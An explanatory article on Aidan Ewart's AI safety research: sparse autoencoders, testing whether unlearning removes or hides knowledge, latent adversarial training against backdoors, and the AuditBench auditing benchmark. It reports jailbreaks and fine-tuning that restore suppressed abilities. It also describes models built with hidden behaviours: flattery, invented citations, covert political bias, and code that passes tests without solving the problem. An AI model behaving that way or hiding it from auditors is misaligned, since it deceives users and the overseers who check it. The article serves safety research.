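# Aidan Ewart's work on sparse autoencoders, unlearning and latent adversarial training

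## Who is Aidan Ewart, and what problems do the papers address?

Aidan Ewart is an AI safety researcher who studies how large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work internally. Ewart has co-written at least six papers since 2023 and was among the lead authors of three of them while a mathematics undergraduate at the University of Bristol. Since January 2026, Ewart has worked on the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

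The papers address two questions. The first is whether people can tell what a model represents from the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The second is whether training meant to remove an unwanted ability actually removes it or only stops it from showing. On a personal website last updated in February 2024, Ewart described these interests as "machine learning model interpretability and alignment robustness". Interpretability is the attempt to explain what happens inside a network. Robustness here means how well a model's good behaviour holds up when somebody tries to break it.

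### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer. The last layer turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The activations depend on the input text, unlike the weights, which are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model is in use.

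Most large language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so an input *x* becomes *x* + *f*(*x*). Later layers can therefore still use what earlier layers computed. The stream has a fixed width, and whatever one layer passes to the next about a token has to fit within it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose streams are 512 and 1,024 numbers wide.

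Most of these numbers do not each stand for one thing, such as "this is a legal term" or "this is a surname". A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that there is little reason to expect the separate coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything on their own. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one recognisable property of the text. The sparse autoencoder, the subject of the 2023 paper, is a second, much smaller network meant to separate these directions.

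The motive was safety as well as curiosity. Companies deploy models whose reasons for a given output nobody understands, and Cunningham and colleagues mention the worry that future systems might deceive people to achieve their goals. If researchers could read activations reliably, they could check a model without having to trust its answers.

### Fine-tuning, suppression and removal

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. They first train a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, from which it learns a great deal, including some things they would rather it didn't know. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. For instance, to get a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb, developers fine-tune it on conversations in which the assistant refuses.

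Unlearning is more ambitious, since it aims to remove the chosen knowledge or ability from the model entirely and keep the rest. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) give two kinds of reason for this in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Some abilities are dangerous in themselves, and models also memorise passages of their training text, which raises privacy and copyright problems.

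If a model fails a quiz on some subject after such training, it may have lost the knowledge or merely stopped producing it. Someone who spoke French as a child but has not used it for thirty years may at first be unable to order a coffee in Lyon. Within two weeks they recover far more than a newcomer could learn in that time, because their French was suppressed rather than removed. Similarly, a suppressed ability in a language model does not show in ordinary use but can be recovered with little effort, while a removed one cannot. A test taken straight after the training does not settle which has happened, because the difference lies partly in how much effort recovery takes.

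Before Ewart and colleagues began this work, there was already evidence that fine-tuning tends to suppress a model's abilities rather than remove them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, cite an earlier paper by Jain and colleagues that likened fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities. Qi and colleagues found more evidence in a 2023 experiment, in which further training on as few as ten examples undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

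How much suppression matters depends on who has access to the model. If users can only type into a chat window, a suppressed ability may stay hidden, although jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) sometimes bring it out. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with modest hardware can fine-tune the model again. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) add that people can also fine-tune models that have leaked or that are offered through commercial fine-tuning services. They explain that testing with prompts alone falls short even for a closed model, because testers cannot try every prompt. There are more possible strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

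This problem and the first one both involve a model's activations. An ability that no longer shows in the model's answers may still leave traces there that a good enough reading method could find. Latent adversarial training, the method of the 2024 paper by Sheshadri and colleagues, also works on activations. An adversary alters them to draw out bad behaviour, and the model is trained to behave well despite the changes.

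### Career and papers

Ewart began the Bristol degree in September 2022, according to one of Ewart's CVs. Another, from early 2024, shows Ewart helping to run the Bristol AI Safety Centre, a small student research group. The software projects on the 2024 CV have little to do with AI. They include a compiler for a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

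The sparse autoencoder project was the first of the papers. Ewart worked on it in 2023 with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that organises much of its work publicly on the chat platform Discord. The forum post announcing the results, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, describes four months of work by three main researchers, Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Ewart. It lists Ewart as the contact for questions about an experiment on indirect object identification, a small sentence-completion task. According to the early-2024 CV, the project also involved coordinating with teams at Anthropic and OpenAI that were pursuing similar ideas.

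The paper's author order varies between versions. The preprint lists Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs first, as equal contributors. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues kept that order when they presented the work at a 2023 workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In the proceedings of the ICLR conference, the paper appears as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), with Ewart fourth and Riggs listed as Logan Smith.

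From January to March 2024 Ewart was in Berkeley, California, as a scholar of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Both of the other main papers list MATS as an affiliation, and their senior authors were Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. Ewart, Aengus Lynch and Phillip Guo shared first authorship of the unlearning paper and decided the order of their names by coin flip. In its acknowledgements Ewart thanks Alex Turner, a researcher known for work on steering models through their activations, for mentorship.

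The latent adversarial training paper has six core contributors and describes each one's role clearly. Ewart led the experiments on removing backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has planted in a model and that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ewart also helped write the paper. The CV describes the MATS work as developing the training method, which is a fair summary of the project, but the credit belongs to the group. The paper lists the core contributors in a semi-random order, with Ewart second, and the journal version, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2025), keeps that order.

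Ewart then interned at Haize Labs in New York from July to October 2024. Haize was a start-up with fewer than five employees that did automated red-teaming, which uses software to search for inputs that make a model misbehave. According to Ewart's CV, the job was to build up that software and devise new automated attacks, with some contract work for Anthropic and some testing of new OpenAI models. Latent adversarial training aims to defend models against attacks of this kind.

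Ewart then became an Anthropic Fellow. At launch, Anthropic described the fellowship as six months of full-time collaboration with its researchers, and said that fellows would not officially be employees. The affiliation appears on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a collection of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours that researchers can use to compare methods for finding these behaviours.

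Aidan Ewart has been a Senior Program Associate, Technical AI Safety, at Coefficient Giving since January 2026, according to the organisation's page on Ewart. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), had earlier funded part of the latent adversarial training project. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge the grant and state that it came without conditions and that the funder had no influence on the paper's content.

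Ewart had a smaller part in two other papers. Che and colleagues' study of model tampering tests many unlearning methods against many attacks. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) connects the two questions by using interpretability to find the parts of a model that look up a fact, then confining the unlearning to those parts.

| Paper | Year and venue | Ewart's role or place |
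| --- | --- | --- |
| Cunningham and colleagues, on sparse autoencoders | Preprint 2023; NeurIPS workshop 2023; ICLR 2024 | Equal contributor with Cunningham and Riggs |
| Lynch and colleagues, on testing unlearning | Preprint 2024 | Equal first author with Lynch and Guo |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, on latent adversarial training | Preprint 2024; *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* 2025 | One of six core contributors; led the backdoor experiments |
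| Guo and colleagues, *Mechanistic Unlearning* | Preprint 2024 | Fourth of five authors |
| Che and colleagues, on model tampering | Preprint 2025 | Eighth of fifteen authors |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, *AuditBench* | Preprint 2026 | Second of eleven authors |

### Forum posts and comments

Much discussion of AI safety takes place on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Ewart has only two co-written posts and about thirteen short comments there. One post announces the 2023 paper. The other, *Sparse Autoencoders: Future Work*, is a list of research ideas written mostly by Logan Riggs, to which Ewart contributed only the section on better training methods.

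The comments are nearly all technical, and several do little more than pass on a reference. In one, Ewart asks a group of researchers whether they know of a related line of work they had not cited. In another, Ewart observes that GPT-4 and GPT-4o split text into tokens differently, so they may well come from separate training runs. A third concerns an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines a model's benchmark results into a single number. Epoch's own analysis found a second dimension in the same data that distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, and Ewart suspects that the index underrates Claude as a result. Ewart has also added a note to the start of a criticism of somebody's method for scoring sparse autoencoders, saying that the criticism rested on a misunderstanding and is not relevant.

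None of this is a general statement of Ewart's views on AI risk. The LessWrong profile includes the claim that most of the risk comes from models much smarter than today's, but this seems to be another person's remark, because it is followed by a question about why that is "your intuition". Ewart does give an opinion on the shared research in a comment about how sparse autoencoders should be built, but warns that the co-authors may disagree.

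Ewart was measured even about sparse autoencoders. While praising another researcher's post about them, Ewart wrote of often being "unable to guess why people I don't know are excited about SAEs", because there seemed to be a few partly conflicting reasons for the excitement.

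## Can a sparse autoencoder split a model's activity into readable features?

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron, meaning one number in a network's activations, can be hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues looked for the coordinate of the residual stream that best tracked apostrophes. Its highest values occurred mostly on apostrophes, but lower values occurred on a mixture of other tokens. On average, the stream's coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions.

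Superposition would explain this. A stream 512 numbers wide has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and ordinary text has far more properties than that. If a model stores extra features, their directions have to overlap, and reading one feature then picks up a little of the others. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this interference. The researchers trained very small networks on artificial data and found that the benefit of storing extra features outweighs the interference when each feature is rarely active. For example, a sentence is seldom about French cooking, contract law and Python code at once, so the features for those topics can overlap and rarely interfere.

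A single neuron responds to unrelated things because the overlapping feature directions have components along many neurons. For example, if one feature points along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), the first neuron's activation rises with both.

If only a few features are active on any token, researchers can try to recover them by searching for a set of directions such that every activation vector is a sum of just a few of those directions. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning, and neuroscientists had already used it to study the visual cortex.

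### The 2023 method

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its own input. The one in the 2023 paper has a single hidden layer and computes

c = ReLU(M**x** + **b**)

**x̂** = Mᵀc

**x** is an activation vector from the language model, and each row of M is one feature in the dictionary. Multiplying M by **x** measures how far **x** points along each feature. The biases **b** are learned numbers that shift these measurements up or down, and ReLU replaces any negative results with zero. The resulting list, c, gives the activity of each feature. The second line multiplies each feature by its activity and adds the results to produce the reconstruction, **x̂**.

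Training adjusts M and **b** to lower the loss

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second adds up the entries of c and multiplies the total by α, a number the researchers choose. A larger α leaves fewer features active. Each row of M must have length 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the rows longer and the entries of c smaller, without using fewer features.

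For example, suppose a two-number activation **x** is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The three measurements are 3, 4 and 5 before the biases are added.

| Biases **b** | Activity c | Reconstruction **x̂** | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−3, −4, 0) | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 5α |
| (0, 0, −5) | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 7α |
| (0, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 5) | (6, 8) | 25 + 12α |

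With no biases, all three features are active and the reconstruction is twice as large as **x**. The other two settings both reconstruct **x** exactly, but the one that uses only the feature (0.6, 0.8) has a lower loss.

In real training, the same biases have to work for every input. The biases in the top row turn the input (6, 0) into (5.16, 2.88), which is a poor copy. The penalty also gives a slightly wrong copy a lower loss than a perfect one. If the bias on (0.6, 0.8) drops from 0 to −α/2, the loss on (3, 4) falls from 5α to 5α − α²/4. So even an autoencoder with exactly the right directions will usually have some reconstruction error, which matters for Ewart's later arguments.

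The method takes little compute and needs no labelled data. Cunningham and colleagues trained each dictionary on 5 to 50 million activation vectors in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

### What the dictionaries contained

Cunningham and colleagues scored thousands of features with an automated procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads five text fragments on which a feature is highly active and writes a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on ten other fragments, half chosen because the feature is highly active on them and half chosen at random. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the feature's interpretability score. In one dictionary, a feature that GPT-4 described as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one it described as legal terms and court references scored 0.19.

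Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features per method in Pythia-70M. They compared the autoencoder's features with the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, while ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. The autoencoder's features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but were about level with ICA by layer 4 and had almost no advantage in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features in late layers may be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the scoring procedure does not check.

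These scores are evidence that the features are readable, but not much evidence for superposition. Dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, though the smaller dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately.

The name-completion task tested whether the features affect what the model does. In a typical example, Alice and Bob go to the store, Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model should name Bob. The researchers ran Pythia-410M on this sentence and on a copy with Vanessa in place of Bob, then edited the activations from the first run towards those of the second:

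**x**′ = **x** + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)**f**ⱼ

The sum runs over the features **f**ⱼ they chose to edit, and c̄ⱼ is the activity of feature *j* in the Vanessa sentence. An algorithm used 50 examples to rank the features by how much each edit helped. The dictionary needed fewer and smaller edits than PCA to shift the model's predictions by the same amount. A dictionary trained with α = 0 had no such advantage, so the advantage seems to come from sparsity. But the sparsest dictionaries could not bring the predictions all the way to the target, because they had lost too much information. In a comment from the time, Ewart described the result as steering, since editing a few relevant features could change the model's answer from one name to the other.

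The paper also examines individual features by hand. One fires only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the probability that the next token is "s", as in "let's". Two others respond to apostrophes in different settings, such as "I'll" and "don't". Because the researchers went looking for these features, the examples show that such clean features exist but not how common they are.

Cunningham and colleagues report that their dictionaries missed some of the information in the model's activity. When they replaced the activity at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with a dictionary's reconstruction of it, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is a large increase, since perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. The method also worked poorly on MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each token's vector separately. Many of the features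 it learned there never fired. In one MLP dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features were active enough to score.

### Ewart on reconstruction and better training

Ewart had early doubts about reducing reconstruction error, the obvious remedy for so much missing information, but was open to trying it at first. In the "Better Training Methods" section of Logan Riggs's September 2023 list of research ideas, Ewart suggested trying FISTA, an algorithm that searches separately for the best sparse code for each activation, whereas an autoencoder produces the code in one pass. Ewart also suggested training the dictionary as an autoencoder and then refining it with FISTA, or, more ambitiously, trying nonlinear autoencoders, which might reveal information that transformers do not store as linear directions. Ewart reported trouble getting the more powerful methods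 to converge and warned that sparse features may stop being readable as methods grow more complex.

Anthropic's experience soon gave some support to the warning. Ewart noted in a later comment that Anthropic had found FISTA dictionaries less useful than autoencoders, even though the FISTA dictionaries achieve lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity.

The 2023 autoencoder uses one matrix both to detect features and to write them back, partly because its designers expected the two directions to be nearly the same. Ewart questioned this choice in the same comment. With separate matrices, a detector can subtract one feature's signal from another's, which may remove interference between features that overlap but never occur together. In the example above, a detector that reads along (1, −0.75) and writes along (1, 0) gives 6 for the input (6, 0) and 0 for (3, 4), without any bias.

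Ewart later argued that reconstruction loss mainly keeps features from collapsing onto one another, in reply to a researcher who had described it as training the features to approximate what the network does. In artificial tests, autoencoders can find the right directions while their reconstructions are still imperfect, so it might be a mistake to optimise hard for reconstruction. Ewart also pointed to a 2011 paper on independent component analysis in which reconstruction loss encourages directions to be perpendicular without strictly requiring it.

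The reply was that reconstruction with this kind of sparsity penalty can leave two features pointing in exactly the same direction. Both positions have merit, depending on the design. Suppose the dictionary contains (0.6, 0.8) twice. If the encoder and decoder share a matrix and have no biases, both copies activate at 5 on the input (3, 4). The reconstruction is then twice the input, and training to reduce that error pushes the copies apart. With separate matrices, each copy can activate at 2.5 instead, so the duplicate does not increase the loss.

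### How the claim has held up

Researchers at Anthropic published similar results from a one-layer transformer in October 2023, and by 2024 Anthropic had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) controlled sparsity directly by keeping a fixed number of features active, a design known as TopK. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* they describe a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, and they too say that better reconstruction and sparsity are not the ultimate goal.

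Scaling up showed that the method works on large models, but not that its features are useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this with probes, which are small classifiers that read a property of the text from a model's activations. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, to test whether results improved when probes built on autoencoder features were added to the standard methods to choose from. With plenty of data, an autoencoder probe looked like the best choice on 14 of the tasks, but adding the option slightly lowered average performance. It gave no average benefit with scarce or unbalanced data either. With noisy labels, or when the test texts differed from the training texts, plain logistic regression on the raw activations did better than the autoencoder probes.

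A team at Google DeepMind reported much the same in March 2025. Its autoencoder probes performed worse on unfamiliar data than probes on the original activations, according to *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026). The DeepMind study is not fully independent of the earlier one, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

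One cause may be feature absorption. A feature for words starting with S can end up activating only on short ones, because a more specialised feature activates on the rest. The reconstruction stays accurate with fewer active features, but anyone relying on the S feature will miss many words that start with S. Narayanaswamy and colleagues reduced absorption by replacing 30 per cent of the training text's tokens with dots, which breaks up words that usually occur together. The gains were modest and mostly limited to very sparse dictionaries, and probes on raw activations still did better on unfamiliar data.

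There may also be no single correct dictionary. A larger dictionary contains finer versions of a smaller one's features, some entirely new features, and some that combine several old ones. Cunningham and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2023, when they varied α and found that accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly and no decomposition stood out. Some features may not be single directions. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that other researchers have found circular features that need two dimensions.

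For reasons like these, some interpretability researchers turned from activations to weights. Apollo Research's *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* splits a network's weights into components, so that only a few are needed for any one input. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the 2023 autoencoder paper, worked on it. When the team announced the method, Ewart asked whether they knew of task arithmetic, in which researchers add and subtract the weight changes produced by fine-tuning, and why they had not cited it. Sharkey replied that they knew of similar work but not the task arithmetic paper. He wrote that they aimed to take one network apart, whereas task arithmetic is more about editing models and comparing similar ones, and he thought a citation could be argued either way. The first version of the method worked only on toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), including Sharkey,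 have since decomposed a small language model, and in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* they consider the approach more or less ready for larger ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the autoencoders. The team first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, and almost all of the features when they were equally common. Ewart had argued that an autoencoder can find good features without good reconstruction, and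 this experiment shows that reconstruction can also be fairly good when most of the features are wrong.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders on real models with versions in which one component stayed at or close to its random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour.

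This weakens the 2023 interpretability result, though perhaps less than it appears from the numbers. Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with random directions and found that the features did much better, but they hadn't trained anything to decide when the random directions should fire. A trained detector can make even a random direction look meaningful. On the other hand, one of the new baselines lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular, the baseline can still learn a lot within that limit.

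Defenders of sparse autoencoders mostly argue that critics have tested them on the wrong task. An autoencoder can find properties nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs somebody to name the property in advance. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view after reviewing 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They recommend starting with an ordinary probe when the property is known, and using an autoencoder when a reusable list of features would help with discovery or with many different questions.

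There is also newer evidence that some features do what their labels suggest. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that about a quarter of the features in autoencoders for two Gemma-2 models point to a coherent group of output tokens, though the exact share depends on the cut-offs they chose. In tests on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of these features changed the model's score for the expected token more than removing another feature of matched size in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. The apostrophe feature is therefore not an isolated case. But most features did not point to a coherent group of tokens, and a list of readable features is still far from a complete account of a model.

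### AuditBench: searching for hidden behaviours

An auditor of an AI model has to find behaviours that nobody has named in advance, and AuditBench tests autoencoders on this task. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model in the benchmark one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Asking a model about its behaviour does not readily reveal it.

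The auditor is an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it also has one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them is right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each model with each of 13 tool set-ups.

Some tools are black-box, meaning they only control the model's input and read its output. Others are white-box, meaning they read or change its activations. For the sparse autoencoder tool, the researchers ran each model on 50 general questions, recorded the 50 most active features at every token, and discarded positions where the features had no common theme.

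The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. The best tools were black-box and used a second model to write many varied prompts. Success rose to 58.0 per cent when the model under investigation continued plain text, to 53.2 per cent when it wrote the user's next message, and to 51.6 per cent when the tool supplied the opening words of its reply. The same three techniques gave no improvement over chat when the agent had to write the inputs itself.

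White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but made little difference or did harm on harder groups. A tool that pushes activations towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because it led models to report faults they did not have. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group.

Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some of the models express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific laws. On one of these models, the agent succeeded once in 16 runs with chat alone and eight times with the autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But the agent succeeded 15 times with each of two prompting tools.

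Another model writes code that passes a programming problem's tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder gave the agent the right clue by showing features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think a better set-up could get more out of the tools, and a stronger agent might well have followed up the clue. Another limitation is that the autoencoder's developers built it for the standard version of Llama 3.3 70B, so its dictionary may have had no entries for any new features that a new behaviour created in the altered models.

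## Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

### The "Who's Harry Potter" model

People who test unlearning search a model for knowledge that somebody has tried to remove. Lynch and colleagues did this with "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat that two Microsoft researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books.

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) explains why penalising a model whenever it predicts the next word correctly is a bad way to make it unlearn a book. Most words in a novel depend on ordinary English, not on the plot. If the model completes "Hello. My name is" with "Harry", a penalty mostly damages its understanding of "my name is".

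They instead gave the model something bland to predict in place of each telling word. With GPT-4's help, they listed about 1,500 names and phrases from the books along with generic substitutes, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch. They made these substitutions in the text and recorded the original model's scores, **s**, for every possible next token. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it favour Harry Potter words even more, and recorded its scores, **b**, on the unaltered text. They then combined the two:

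**g** = **s** − 5 · ReLU(**b** − **s**)

This lowers the score of any token that the book-trained copy scores higher than the original model does. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model to predict the top-scoring token in **g** when given the unaltered books. After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22 per cent to zero. The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the model's original training.

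Eldan and Russinovich measured the result with a score they called Familiarity. The model continues passages related to Harry Potter, and GPT-4 grades each continuation. A name or detail unique to the books earns 1 point. A detail that fits the theme, such as a wizard the prompt did not hint at, earns 0.2, and anything else earns 0. Familiarity is the average grade. If 5 continuations in 100 contain an explicit reference and 20 a thematic one, the score is (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.09.

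They measured a drop in Familiarity from 0.290 to 0.007, with only small losses on general benchmarks. They warned that their prompts might miss knowledge that a more adversarial test would find, and released the model so that others could look for it.

### Eight tests

Lynch and colleagues measured a Familiarity of 0.09, 77 per cent below that of the original Llama 2. The forgetting was substantial, though less complete than the first figures suggested. None of the 17 earlier papers they surveyed had tested unlearning with jailbreaks or other languages, and only one had tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

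They began by translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian. The unlearned model still scored lower than the original, so the forgetting carried over from English. This is fairly weak evidence, because the original model also did much worse in these languages, which left less room for the score to fall. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that direct questions in Russian easily drew Harry Potter facts from a model after unlearning. The two results may be compatible, since answering a question is a different task from continuing a story.

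Two jailbreak prompts, one casting the model as an expert and one appealing to sympathy, raised Familiarity modestly. Familiarity also rose when Lynch and colleagues put either the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the series before each prompt. They tried to keep the answers out of the summaries.

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about 1 or 10 per cent of the series. Training on the larger set raised Familiarity close to the original model's starting level, although the original model stayed ahead after the same training. It is unclear how much of this gain was recovered knowledge, because the sentences are full of names that count towards the Familiarity score. The model may have learned some of them afresh or just become more inclined to write about Harry Potter.

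For the fifth test, they replaced Familiarity with 1,239 trivia questions, and the unlearned model now did about as well as the original. It did slightly better on short-answer questions and slightly worse on questions with two options. Unlearning is unlikely to have added knowledge, so the small improvement probably comes from noise or a difference in how the two models phrase their answers.

The change of measure matters because Familiarity favors the method it was designed to judge. A model scores higher on Familiarity by writing words specific to Harry Potter, and Eldan and Russinovich had trained theirs to write something else in those places. A model that retained all the information in the books but avoided the names would score close to zero, yet it could still answer a two-option question by writing A or B. Avoiding names cannot fully explain the difference between the measures,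 since many short answers also need names. The training mostly changed how the model continues text about Harry Potter and seems to have left question answering largely unaffected.

For the sixth test, Lynch and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to pick the correct option from the residual stream activations. On easy questions, where the wrong option was less plausible, the probes did equally well on the original and unlearned models, and better than the original model's own answers. On hard questions, they did slightly better on the original model. Probes trained without labelled answers were more erratic, especially on the unlearned model.

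The last two tests compared the method with prompting and looked for side effects. Telling the original Llama 2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter lowered its Familiarity, but not to the level of the unlearned model, so the fine-tuning achieved more than an instruction did. The fine-tuning also lowered Familiarity in four of the five related domains tested, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

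### Beyond one model

These results concern one method, one fairly small model and one fictional world. Eldan and Russinovich suspected that the books' distinctive vocabulary made them easier to unlearn than a textbook would be. Supporting a general claim about unlearning would require tests of other methods and other kinds of knowledge.

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) adapted some of the eight tests. They applied two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), to two newer models, with biology and cybersecurity as the subjects to forget. LLMU penalises correct predictions on the unwanted text. RMU pushes the model's activations on that text towards a random vector and keeps its activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

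Some of their headline figures need careful reading. They report a 1,750 per cent increase in accuracy when they translated cybersecurity questions into Farsi, but accuracy rose only from 1.0 to 17.8 per cent, still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The model scored so low because it seldom chose an option. After translation it answered roughly 38 per cent of the questions and got 47 per cent of those right, about the same accuracy as the original model. This suggests that unlearning had mainly trained it not to answer.

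Their fine-tuning result is stronger. They trained the unlearned models further on general web text, which is a poor way to teach biology. RMU had lowered a Llama 3 model's score on biology questions from 69.6 to 13.6 per cent, and the further training raised it to 69.5 per cent. In most cases, 100 training steps were enough for full recovery.

Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a cleaner relearning test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning reveal nothing about it. For example, if unlearning has removed the year the World Health Organization began, the weights should not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been if it had begun in 1949 instead of 1948. Formally, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I measures how much one reveals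 about the other.

To approximate this, they unlearn a large set of facts, retrain the model on 628 of them and test it on 157 others. They choose facts such as the years of unrelated events, so that knowing one does not help in guessing another. Retraining therefore cannot teach the model the test answers, but it can undo a general suppression of them. Across three unlearning methods, the retrained models reached at least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

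Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then unlearned them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, so, unlike in their other results, little usable information seems to have survived. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove than those from a model's original training. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model some facts and then unlearn them will make unlearning look more effective than it usually is.

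### Choosing where to edit

Ewart co-wrote two more papers on this question. The first, *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tests whether forgetting lasts better when researchers carefully choose which parts of the model to change.

Earlier interpretability research suggested that models recall a fact in stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, certain MLP layers add information about the athlete's sport to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual ways of locating a fact, which measure how strongly each component affects the output, tend to pick out the later components. Changing those could stop the model from giving the answer while leaving the fact in place.

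To find the earlier layers, they trained probes throughout the network and noted where the athlete's sport suddenly became easy to read. They then fine-tuned only those layers in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they trained the models to give a wrong sport for each of 16 or 64 athletes, and also trained on other athletes and ordinary text to limit side effects. For comparison, they edited the same number of weights in components chosen by output-based methods, and also fine-tuned the whole model.

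When the questions changed to multiple choice, only the edits to the lookup layers still worked well, outperforming the alternatives by more than 40 per cent. Guo and colleagues also retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered about 20 per cent of the forgotten information after edits to the lookup layers, and as much as 63 per cent after edits guided by causal tracing, one of the output-based methods. After output-based edits, probes could still identify the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy.

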